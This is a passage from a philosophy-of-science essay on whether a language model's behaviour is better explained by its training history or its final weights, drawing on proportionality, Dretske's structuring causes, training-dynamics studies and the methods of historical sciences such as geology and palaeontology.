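Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality gives us no good way to rule out descriptions this empty. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. "The target was red, or someone fed the pigeon, or tickled it, or stimulated its brain" covers more of the conditions for pecking than "the target was red". If covering more is better, the longer description should be the better explanation, but it leaves us with almost no idea of what happened.

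Woodward answers that the long description lumps together separate variables. An experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not from responding to tickling. We can represent these facts only if we keep the causes separate. Blanchard adds that an explanation should help us identify which changes would have prevented the outcome. Citing the colour red does that, while the long description leaves open whether we should have changed the target or taken away the food.

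Woodward's reply limits which circuits someone who favours the weights can treat as a single cause. Suppose that 60 of the 100 networks with the behaviour, all trained with the regime, use circuit A, and the other 40 use circuit B, which works quite differently. We can disable A without disabling B, so on Woodward's account we should not merge them. But circuit A alone fits the behaviour less well than the regime does. All the networks with A show the behaviour, but so do 40 of the 140 without it, or 29%. With the regime, 98% of networks show the behaviour, compared with 2% without it. An explanation that lists both circuits separately would capture more of the dependence than either circuit alone, if both have been found. If the 100 networks used 50 different circuits, the regime might be the only simple thing that nearly all of them have in common.

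### Causes that depend on the past

Yablo discusses a similar case in *Wide Causation* (1997) and repeats parts of that discussion in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. Many philosophers think that what a person wants depends partly on things outside the person. On this view, someone on Earth wants water, while an exact double on a planet where a different liquid fills the rivers wants that liquid. Both reach out a hand in the same way, so what is inside them seems enough to explain the movement. Jaegwon Kim asked how facts that depend on distant places and times could help explain what a person does now.

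Yablo replies that proportionality disqualifies a cause only if one of its own parts screens it off, where a part is something the cause's description includes, as being scarlet includes being red. He distinguishes "thick" states, which include the inner condition, from "thin" ones, which don't. For training, "having weights w1 as a result of training with the reward" is thick. It includes having w1, which screens it off, so the reference to training is unnecessary. "Having been trained with the reward" is thin because it doesn't include any particular weights, so the fact that the weights screen it off doesn't count against it.

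Excluding the thin description would require a stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality. Under this principle, a cause must screen off every other candidate and be screened off by none. Yablo rejects it because it would allow no cause to precede its effect, an objection he draws from Bertrand Russell and which also counts against Salmon's rule. He also calculates roughly how often rival causes would eliminate one another. If each has an even chance of screening off any other, two candidates both fail 56% of the time, and five all fail 98% of the time. This nearly happens with Network 41, where the regime and the exact weights come very close to screening each other off, so superproportionality would leave hardly anything as a cause of the network's behaviour.

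Yablo then describes cases in which an outside fact fits the effect better than an inner one. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto the roof. Many different brain states would count as wanting this, and they may share nothing that an anatomist could describe. Their relation to the roof unites them. Training could likewise unite 50 circuits that have nothing else in common.

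Another of his cases is a contestant who wins a quiz about snack food. Explaining the win by the belief that salty snacks make people thirsty would be too specific, because with other questions the contestant would have relied on other beliefs. The contestant won because the contestant's beliefs about snack food were mostly true. A language model that passes a geography test is similar. If a country had moved its capital before the developers collected the data, the weights and the correct answer would both have been different, and the model would still have passed. The accuracy of the training data explains the pass better than the particular facts stored in the weights do, but it explains less well why the model named one city rather than another.

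Yablo does not always favor outside causes. According to Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he thinks an inner state and an outward-looking one can each be a "local maximum". Each contains some irrelevant detail, but removing it would leave a less natural description, one that groups together things with little in common. The same could be true of the training regime and a circuit. This seems the right way to treat them, but philosophers have no agreed measure of naturalness, so it will not settle close cases.

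### When many histories lead to one result

The argument for citing a regime assumes that some facts about training matter, but in other cases much of the history is itself irrelevant. *Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) describes explanations in which many different histories would have led to the same result. The best-known example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females.

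Every offspring has one father and one mother. If males are scarce, the average male therefore has more offspring than the average female, and parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. When that tendency is inherited, it spreads until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens if females are scarce. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* lists some of the conditions this requires, including random mating and parents who differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. Under these conditions, the ratio of males to females moves to one to one and stays there. A biologist can give this explanation without knowing whether males or females were once scarce, and finding out would not improve it.

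The earlier model with a single weight, θ, can work in the same way. Let the data be 1 and 3, and let each training step move θ halfway towards their mean, which is 2. If θ starts at 0, it goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If it starts at 10, it goes to 6, then 4, then 3. After enough steps, θ is very close to 2 either way, and the model prints "low" because θ is below 2.5. The starting value and the path make no difference to this output, just as the shade of red makes no difference to the peck.

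But the data matter, since without the 1 the model would, as before, print "high". The equilibrium explanation leaves out the path but keeps the data and the rule for changing θ, which are both facts about training. Fisher's explanation also depends on history, because the conditions must have held for enough generations for the ratio to settle. So Sober's point counts against a step-by-step account of training but not against an explanation that cites the data and the rule.

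Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues more radically that many equilibrium explanations in biology are so idealised that they don't accurately represent the causes of the outcome. If he is right, an equilibrium explanation might give conditions under which training ends in a certain behaviour without describing how any actual run got there. It would still be about training, but not about the causal history Lewis had in mind.

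### How far outcomes vary between seeds

Real networks could converge to a single behaviour even though they don't converge to a single set of weights. Researchers can test this by repeating a training run with different seeds and comparing how the trained networks behave.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and trained them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

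The shared regime therefore explains the standard scores well, since they hardly depend on the seed. It can't explain why one copy handled the doctor and the lawyer much better than another, because both copies had the same regime. To explain that difference, we need either the details that differed between the runs or some fact about the resulting weights.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) links a broad feature of the weights to how models handle unfamiliar text. The researchers took pairs of trained text classifiers and gradually blended the weights of one into those of the other. Within some groups of models, the blends performed well throughout, but blends between groups performed worse near the midpoint. The groups also handled unfamiliar kinds of text differently, with one largely ignoring word order and another relying on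 rules of thumb about sentence structure.

Belonging to a cluster is a broad property, because a cluster contains many different sets of exact weights, just as red includes many exact shades. It also distinguishes between models trained under the same regime, as the argument for the weights requires. These models ended up in different clusters because of differences in seed and data order, and nobody has a short description of those differences. For this behaviour, then, the weights provide a better broad explanation than the training does.

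These were small changes to an existing model. For models trained from scratch, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training generally followed much the same course whatever the seed, although a few runs were outliers. Where that holds, the seed is irrelevant detail and the regime is a good level at which to explain the result. The outliers need a further explanation, as do the two failures in the example of the 100 seeds.

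Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found less agreement in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. On some tasks, models that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Making the models larger gradually changed the share in each group, even when a single series of models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Model size or training regime can then explain how common an ability is, but may explain much less about whether a particular network has it. If a behaviour appeared in 60 of 100 seeds with a regime and 40 of 100 without it, knowing whether a network had the regime would remove only 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the behaviour, compared with 0.86 in the original example, while knowing the weights would still remove all the uncertainty.

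One training run can also contain both stable and unstable causes. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, the worked examples were a stable cause and the individual blocks of text were unstable ones. Only the worked examples belong in a general explanation of why models trained this way can do the test problems. But a particular block may still have made a difference to one model, and an explanation of why that model got a certain problem right may need to include it.

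## Explaining how a network works and explaining why it came to work that way

Training and weights may answer different questions rather than compete to answer the same one. The weights explain how a network turns a prompt into a reply, and the training explains why the network has weights that do this. If so, training is still useful for explaining the weights, even if the weights screen it off from the behaviour. In the worked example, the reward for creature words makes a network much more likely to end up with w1. The reward therefore helps explain why a network has w1, which citing w1 can't do.

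### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske developed this idea for animals and people in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. When the day gets warmer, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The owner may have wired it that way to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather. Whatever the reason, the owner's wiring is the structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect.

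Whether a cause counts as structuring or triggering depends on which effect we have in mind. Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of the connection it sets up.

Dretske wanted to show that what an animal has learned helps to explain what it does, even though its nerves and muscles produce every movement. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A brain state, C, occurs when the light is on and so indicates the light. At first C has no effect on what the rat does with the lever. After enough rewards, C makes the rat press it (movement M). The light triggers today's press, and the training explains why C leads to M rather than another movement. If the food had not depended on the light, C would never have gained this control. Dretske concludes that C controls M because of what C indicated.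 He also counts the whole process of C causing M as the behaviour, so neuroscience can explain the movement while learning explains the behaviour.

A language model has counterparts to all of these. The prompt is the triggering cause. It produces a temporary pattern of activity inside the network, which corresponds to C, and the pattern raises the probability of the word "goblin", which corresponds to M. The weights are the wiring, and the reward for creature words is a structuring cause.

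On Dretske's theory, a brain state's meaning depends on its history, but he accepted that the past makes no difference to a single event once the present is given. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) quotes him granting that an event without its meaning but "otherwise the same, will have exactly the same effects". He thought meaning could still help to explain a pattern, namely why events of one type cause events of another.

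### Kim and competing explanations

Jaegwon Kim's 1991 essay *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* treats Dretske's account as an attempt to show how mental states can be causes. Ludwig cites other work by Kim for the principle that we should not accept two complete and independent explanations of the same thing. This principle creates a difficulty for Dretske's account of the rat, because learning can affect what the rat does today only through the change it left in the rat's brain. That change exists now, and it is enough to make C cause M. A rat with the same connections would press the lever when the light came on even if it had never been trained. So it doesn't seem to help that Dretske has moved from explaining the movement to explaining why C causes it, since the present connections screen off the learning in both cases.

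Dretske could reply that "Why does C cause M?" is ambiguous. Warm weather opens the garage door because a wire runs from the thermostat to the motor, and also because the owner put the wire there. The wire makes the process possible now, but it can't explain how the process came to exist, because it is part of what we want to explain. I think this reply succeeds, but it lets a critic agree that learning explains why the rat has certain connections and still insist that only the connections explain why it presses the lever.

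Another possible reply is that trained rats differ in their neural details but share a history in which their food depended on the light. This is the argument from proportionality again and has the same weakness, because a broad enough description of the connections might fit just as well.

According to Ludwig, Dretske conceded in his 1991 replies that he had not clearly separated two problems: how reasons and neuroscience could both explain a movement, and how meaning could explain anything if it depends on facts outside the brain. He said his account was mainly about meaning. That narrows the claim but doesn't obviously remove the difficulty, because the present connections are still sufficient to produce the movement.

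Ludwig adds, crediting Kim, that neuroscientists can describe structuring causes too. They could record how each reward strengthened certain connections without mentioning what C indicated. He also argues that C acquires its meaning, on Dretske's theory, only once it already controls M, so its meaning can't explain how it gained control. C's earlier correlation with the light explains that. Both objections are serious for a theory about meaning, but the explanation still includes history, whether it cites the strengthening of connections during training or the earlier correlation.

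Ludwig also doubts that people who ask for someone's reasons want to know about the past. If you were convinced that a man had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain why he opened the window by saying that he wanted fresh air. Similarly, if a random-number generator happened to produce the weights w1, an engineer could explain how they lead to the word "goblin" exactly as before. Only the explanation of why the network has w1 would change, from a reward to luck. This suggests that the two questions are separate.

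The two explanations are harder to keep apart when behaviour goes beyond what the training rewarded. Ludwig points out that a belief has no fixed effect. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. If learning linked C to one movement, it is unclear how that learning could explain C's part in a quite different one. Dretske (1996) admits in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* that he had not extended his account to novel behaviour, but denies that this is impossible. OpenAI's goblins raise the same problem, because the reward applied to the Nerdy personality but the habit also appeared without that personality. The reward may explain why the model acquired the habit. To explain why the habit spread, we would probably also need to know which parts of the network the different personalities share, which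 is a question about how the network works.

### Proximate and ultimate causes in biology

Biologists have long made a similar distinction. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had prepared the bird to migrate, and the cold air that arrived that night. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species, since birds that stayed north after the insects disappeared would have starved. Mayr thought biologists needed both kinds of answer.

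Natural selection, however, works on populations, and philosophers disagree about whether it explains why any individual has its traits. Elliott Sober compared it to a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why all the pupils can read, but not why any one of them can. In a reply that did not persuade Sober, Karen Neander argued that selection is cumulative. By making a useful trait common, it makes the next useful mutation more likely to occur in an organism that already has that trait. Selection therefore helps explain, she argued, how individuals come to have complex organs such as eyes.

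Training a network is more like teaching a child to read than like admitting a child who can already read. The optimizer changes the network's own weights, so even on Sober's view training can explain why that network tends to behave as it does. If developers train ten copies and release the best one, selection explains why the released model is good, but not why that copy turned out well. If they then use that copy as the starting point for further rounds of training and selection, Neander's argument applies to the later models.

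### The case against studying only finished models

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models develop, applies the biological comparison to research on networks. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she criticises methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. Researchers may wrongly assume that a finished network depends on a striking structure they find in it. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost its original function during training. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function, as she thinks is true of most of our DNA.

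She took an example from her own research. After finding that classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters, she and her colleagues examined earlier checkpoints to make sure that one cluster was not just an earlier stage of another.

Experiments on a finished model don't always expose a vestigial structure. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how such an experiment could mislead. An attention head is a component that determines how much each word in a text contributes to the processing of another. Suppose a head is useful early in training, but the network later develops a better method. By then, other components may be cancelling out the head's output. If a researcher removes the head, those components will still compensate for the missing output, and performance will fall. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the head was doing useful work.

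The cancelling would be a fact about the finished weights, so a thorough enough analysis of them could reveal it. But researchers rarely have such an analysis, and it may be easier to compare checkpoints and see when the head stopped being useful. In cases like this, the training history helps researchers in practice to find out how the network works now.

In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra grants that researchers can establish some claims by studying only the finished model, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some kind of information is available inside the model. She also accepts that watching training is not enough to establish causes and that interventions are needed.

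In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that most researchers in her field want to know how a model works, while she wants to know "why it works that way". Researchers might find a neuron that is active before a model writes French, and produce more French by increasing its activity, without learning why the model works like this. Saphra thinks knowing why matters for predicting what a model will do. In principle, the training history can't improve a prediction made from the complete weights and the prompt, because they screen it off. But the history could still help people who can't interpret the weights, or help predict what models that nobody has trained yet will do.

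Many of the researchers she has in mind work in mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this field as a search for the mechanisms by which trained networks work. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field more strictly. They count an explanation as part of it if the explanation concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to real parts of the model, traces the causal steps to the model's output, and could turn out to be false. They borrow the phrase "explaining why by explaining how" for explanations of this kind.

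This definition excludes training because it specifies what researchers in the field want to explain, which is how a given network computes its outputs. The word "causal" does not itself exclude training, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Salmon and Lewis for their idea of causal explanation, and both philosophers allow causes far in the past.

Even describing what a network represents may involve its past. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and someone could alter the pattern so that the network mistakes an input for one with the property. Researchers can check all three conditions in a finished network. On Dretske's theory, however, the pattern represents the property only if learning gave it its role because of what it indicated, so a claim about what a network represents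 is partly a claim about its history. A trained network and a copy with identical weights that arose by chance would therefore have the same representations by the first standard but not by Dretske's. Williams and colleagues treat what gives a representation its content as a question philosophers can help clarify.

### Neurons that matter mainly at the start

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this with an index that, apart from a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, is:

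selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and b is its average response to all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. The researchers trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data.

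Surprisingly, switching off the most selective neurons in the early and middle parts of the finished networks reduced accuracy less than switching off neurons at random. The selective neurons mattered more only in the last part. Someone with only the final weights could have discovered this. The result shows how much the finished networks rely on these neurons, but it doesn't explain why the neurons exist.

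Checkpoints suggested an answer. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network. Switching off selective neurons did more damage in those first epochs than later, though still less than switching off random neurons.

To test whether training needed the selective neurons, Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network, training five copies under each condition. A strong penalty from the start made the networks significantly less accurate, but the same penalty from epoch 5 onwards left them almost as accurate as networks without one. Starting the penalty at any epoch from 1 to 5 gave similar results, so the sensitive period appears to be the first epoch.

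Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network are a vestige of early training. The final weights support what this claim implies about the present, but only experiments on training could support what it implies about the past, and that evidence is less secure. A penalty one-twentieth as strong had little effect no matter when it began. The strong penalty may disturb a network with random weights in other ways, so it may not be an intervention on selectivity alone. The researchers also don't know how early selectivity would help, and networks slowly recovered if the penalty ended after the first few epochs.

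Saphra told Quanta Magazine that selective neurons are an example of a vestigial property and that preventing them from developing improves performance. This fits earlier work, cited by Ranadive and colleagues, in which reducing selectivity sometimes raised accuracy, but it doesn't fit their own result for the first epoch. The effect seems to depend on when and how strongly researchers suppress selectivity, and perhaps on the network.

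### Suppressing attention to grammar

Evidence from finished models can also conflict. In BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is the verb "builds", one head may give most weight to its subject, "bird", and another to its object, "nests". One team found that removing such heads from a finished model did more harm than removing others. But *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports no significant correlation, across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, between how closely attention followed grammar and how well the copies did on grammar tests.

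Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a paper that Saphra co-wrote, turned to training. They trained BERT with three seeds and saw attention to grammatical neighbours rise abruptly after about 20,000 steps. Scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. Then they changed the objective to

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

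so that a positive λ penalises this kind of attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the averages for three seeds after 100,000 steps. Lower is better for prediction error, and higher is better for the two test scores.

| Attention between linked words | Prediction error | General language tests | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
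| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, which seems too strong. The models that had the penalty throughout still scored 0.67 on the grammar test, where a model must prefer the acceptable sentence in each pair and guessing would score 0.5. The penalty was also still in force when the researchers tested them, so their lower score might reflect what they lacked then rather than what they missed earlier in training.

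The runs with a temporary penalty separate these possibilities better, because all the models were free to develop grammatical attention once the penalty ended. After a brief penalty, attention to grammar rose earlier and more sharply than usual. Prediction also improved slightly, although that advantage was no longer significant after longer training. After a much longer penalty, there was no sharp rise. The models did worst when the penalty ended while they were acquiring a different strategy, which began to appear at around step 6,000. So the timing of the penalty had a lasting effect.

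Any such difference must be reflected in the final weights, or it couldn't affect what the models do. But Chen and colleagues had to train other models to find out that 3,000 steps of discouragement would have helped an ordinary BERT at step 100,000, because nobody could have learned this from the finished model alone.

### Following features through training

Later work tracks much more of what happens inside a network. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia language models, one with 160 million weights and the other with 6.9 billion. They trained a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activity at all of a model's checkpoints with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. The crosscoder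 gives a feature a strength close to zero at checkpoints where it is absent, so researchers can see when it appears and whether it lasts.

Some features existed before training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those persisted. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

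Ge and colleagues also examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". In the smaller model, features for plural nouns emerged before features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Each of three phrase features was the largest contributor to predicting the correct verb at some point in training. The final checkpoint would show which features contribute most at the end of training, but not that others had contributed most earlier.

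It is less clear whether this turnover explains anything about the finished model. An earlier feature may have been a necessary step towards its replacement, or the model might have acquired the replacement without it. Ge and colleagues did not alter the training, so they can't tell which is true. Chen and colleagues did suppress grammatical attention, so they could test whether it mattered.

A general theory of training might eventually reduce the need for such experiments. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to describe training, the network's internal representations and the final weights together, and expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. But it would mainly describe averages and other coarse statistics. It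 might explain why networks trained in a certain way usually develop some kind of feature, but probably not why one company's model developed a tendency to mention goblins.

### When one question has both answers

Whether the two-question view settles the dispute depends on which comparison someone is asking about. Suppose a user asks why the model mentioned a goblin in one reply and not in another. Both replies came from the same model with the same training, so the training can't account for the difference. The explanation has to come from the prompts, the random draws and the way the weights process them. If a developer asks instead why the network ended up with w1 and not w0, the training can explain that, but the weights can't. In these cases the two questions have different kinds of answers, so there is nothing to dispute.

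But people who ask why OpenAI's model talks about goblins often want to know why it does so when an earlier model didn't. The two models differ in both their weights and their training, so an engineer could correctly answer the same question by describing the difference in the weights or by mentioning the reward. To exclude the reward, a defender of the two-question view would have to say that explanations of behaviour must go back no further than the weights, which is Salmon's rule again. Excluding the weights would be equally arbitrary, since someone who hopes to remove the habit by editing them needs to know how they produce it.

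The equation for the worked example includes both explanations, since it multiplies the difference the reward makes to the weights by the difference the weights make to the behaviour. Someone who knew only that the reward leads to w1, or only what w1 does, would have no reason to connect the reward with goblins.

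## How historical sciences infer the past from its traces

OpenAI could connect its model's goblins with a reward because it had records of the training. Geologists and palaeontologists have no such records of the events they study, so they infer those events from traces, which are present features that a past event left behind, such as fossils, craters and layers of ash. The later state is the evidence, and the cause is what they want to find. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the probabilities that link a cause to its effects also limit how well anyone can infer the cause from those effects.

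### Why one event leaves many traces

In 1979 David Lewis described the asymmetry of overdetermination, a feature of the world that makes such inferences possible. In his sense, a set of facts determines an event if those facts and the laws of nature together guarantee that the event happened. Lewis thought that most events leave many separate sets of later facts, each enough on its own to determine the event, but that there is seldom more than one such set among earlier facts.

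The philosopher Carol Cleland's *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002) bases its account of historical science on the idea that an event usually leaves many traces, a few of which are enough to infer it. When a baseball breaks a window, glass lands all over the room, and a few pieces are enough to show what happened. Someone who wants to hide a shooting has to remove footprints, fingerprints, particles of skin and disturbed dust, whereas preventing it takes only a decision not to fire the gun. Predicting what an event will cause is harder, because the outcome also depends on other conditions. A short circuit doesn't determine that a house will burn down, for example, because the fire also needs something flammable and a lack of sprinklers.

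*Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* (Cleland, 2012) makes the same comparison with volcanoes. Geologists are confident that a huge eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, and a small part of the ash and rock it left would be enough to show this. They find it much harder to predict when Vesuvius will next erupt.

A few pieces of glass don't guarantee that the window broke, since a prankster could have scattered them. Cleland answers that fakes usually leave traces of their own, which makes it very probable that the window broke. That is all a historical scientist needs, but it is weaker than the guarantee Lewis claimed.

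Cleland bases the asymmetry on physics. Eruptions and similar processes are irreversible under the second law of thermodynamics, and waves spread outwards from their source instead of converging on it. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, shows how a one-way pattern can arise even from reversible rules. The model is a grid of cells that change by such rules, so its exact state fixes its past as well as its future. If the grid starts in a suitable state and we describe it only coarsely, it behaves like a random process in which causes always come before their effects.

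### The search for a smoking gun

Cleland divides typical historical research into two stages. Scientists first propose several competing hypotheses, each of which attributes a puzzling collection of traces to a common cause. Then they look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals do. Her main example is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period, roughly 65 million years ago. *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (Cleland, 2013) lists the explanations that palaeontologists were considering before 1980, including climate change, volcanic eruptions, disease, a nearby supernova and a meteorite impact. There was no strong evidence for any of them.

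In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his son Walter reported that the thin layer of rock marking the end of the Cretaceous contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. They had been trying to find out how long the layer took to form. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank with the iron when the planet formed. Many meteorites contain more of it, and volcanoes can bring it up from the mantle, so these were the two main candidates for the source of the extra iridium. A volcanic source was attractive because vast lava flows in India date from about the same time.

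Quartz grains from the same layer had crossing sets of parallel fractures, which only enormous pressure can produce. People had found such grains only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, and later fieldwork failed to show that eruptions could produce them. This convinced most geologists that there had been an impact. They later found a crater of the right age, 200 to 300 kilometres across, on Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Failing to find one would hardly have weakened the case for an impact, because a meteorite would probably have hit the ocean, where the movement of the sea floor could have destroyed the crater.

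Palaeontologists still doubted that the impact had caused the extinctions. If it had, the extinctions would have been worldwide and sudden, but the fossil record was too coarse to distinguish a few years from 10,000 or even 500,000. Peter Ward therefore studied ammonites, extinct sea animals with coiled shells and a much fuller fossil record than the dinosaurs. On the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, the last ammonites lay 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that they had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. But just up the coast in France, Ward found plenty within a metre of the boundary. Botanists found abundant pollen from flowering plants right up to the boundary and, just above it, abundant spores from ferns, which quickly colonise devastated land. In 2010 a team of 32 scientists reviewed two decades of research and concluded that the impact was still the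 best explanation.

None of this evidence rules out an epidemic. Cleland points out that disease could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before or after the impact. But palaeontologists stopped taking the idea seriously once they knew about the iridium. That seems reasonable, since good evidence of one event that could have caused the extinctions leaves less reason to suppose another. However, a smoking gun favours one hypothesis only over others already proposed, and Cleland accepts that a new hypothesis may do better.

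### Traces that exist and traces that people can use

Lewis's thesis is about which facts exist, whether or not anyone can discover them. Cleland grants that some traces may be too small, scattered or complicated for humans to decode. Derek Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, objects that her conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Later facts may overdetermine a past event even though the evidence scientists have underdetermines it, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of the event. For example, light from the scene of an ancient crime may still be travelling through space, but no one can catch up with it.

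Turner's objection seems right. Cleland wanted to show that historical science is as good a source of knowledge as experimental science, and the existence of traces isn't enough to show that. She replies that because most events leave so many traces, scientists can never rule out finding a decisive one. That gives them a good reason to keep looking, but not to expect success in any particular case.

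Aviezer Tucker argued in 2011 that philosophers cannot settle in general how far traces overdetermine or underdetermine the past. He held that this is an empirical question, which each historical science has to answer for its own subject. The extinction research supports this view, because ammonites and pollen helped settle what the dinosaur fossils had left open.

Turner's later work, *Historical geology* (2013), also limits how widely the smoking-gun account applies, but accepts that it fits much of what geologists do. One example is a long basalt ridge in Connecticut, formed about 200 million years ago by magma that flowed either straight up through cracks or sideways. Geologists found from the rotation of crystals in the rock that magma had spread outwards from a finger-like plume and then partly flowed back, which supported a modified version of the sideways hypothesis.

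But no single fossil could be a smoking gun for the "Lilliput effect", the tendency for animals that appear in the fossil record just after a mass extinction to be smaller than those before it, because the effect is a pattern across a vast number of fossils. Historical scientists also rely on models, such as climate simulations that test whether a frozen Earth could have kept a belt of open water near the equator.

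Turner and Cleland also disagree about prediction. Cleland argues that predictions about the past are usually too vague to fail. Ward expected to find ammonites just below the boundary, but failing to find them at any one cliff would not have refuted the impact hypothesis. Turner thinks Cleland's view of what counts as a prediction is too narrow. Whoever is right, the ammonites in France were good evidence whether or not Ward had expected them.

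### Past events as evidence for one another

Adrian Currie (2016) argues in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* that traces are only one kind of evidence about the past. Hypotheses about past events also support one another, he argues, because the events themselves depended on one another. Sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, could grow from about 5 kilograms to fifty tons in around twenty years. Cold-blooded animals grow too slowly for that, so sauropods were probably warm-blooded. But warm-blooded animals need a great deal of food, and even a five-ton elephant spends sixteen hours a day browsing. If sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts with little effort.

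Sauropods' anatomy suggests that they could eat enough to be warm-blooded. A long neck let them reach plenty of food without moving their bodies, and they saved time by swallowing plants without chewing. Researchers have fermented ferns and other descendants of Jurassic plants to estimate how nourishing a sauropod's diet was. Evidence that sauropods could feed this way makes it more credible that they were warm-blooded, and evidence that they grew rapidly makes it more credible that they fed this way.

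A past event can also be evidence about an earlier one. Some geologists think that the Earth froze over at least twice in the period before the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared in a relatively short time. The ancestors of those animals must have survived the cold, so the explosion gives us reason to think that the freeze was incomplete.

Such reasoning risks counting the same evidence twice. If the only reason to think that sauropods ate so much were that they were warm-blooded, their appetite could not support the claim that they were warm-blooded. Currie avoids this by citing independent evidence for each hypothesis. He also denies that coherence alone supports the hypotheses, and attributes their support to real dependencies between past events.

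In *Stepping forwards by looking back*, Currie (2021) argues that the debate has focused on the information that geological time destroys, and draws attention to what happens to data after scientists collect them. Old data can become useful again for questions the original researchers never asked. Scientists may therefore be able to infer more about an event even as its physical traces decay.

### How information fades along a chain

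Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, use probability theory to work out how fast traces lose their value. They start with a system that is always in state 0 or state 1. If it was in state 0 in the past, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96, and if it was in state 1, it is in state 1 now with probability 0.98. Finding it in state 0 today therefore favours the hypothesis that it was in state 0 before, by a ratio of 0.96/0.02 = 48. They adopt the convention that a ratio of 8 separates weak from strong evidence.

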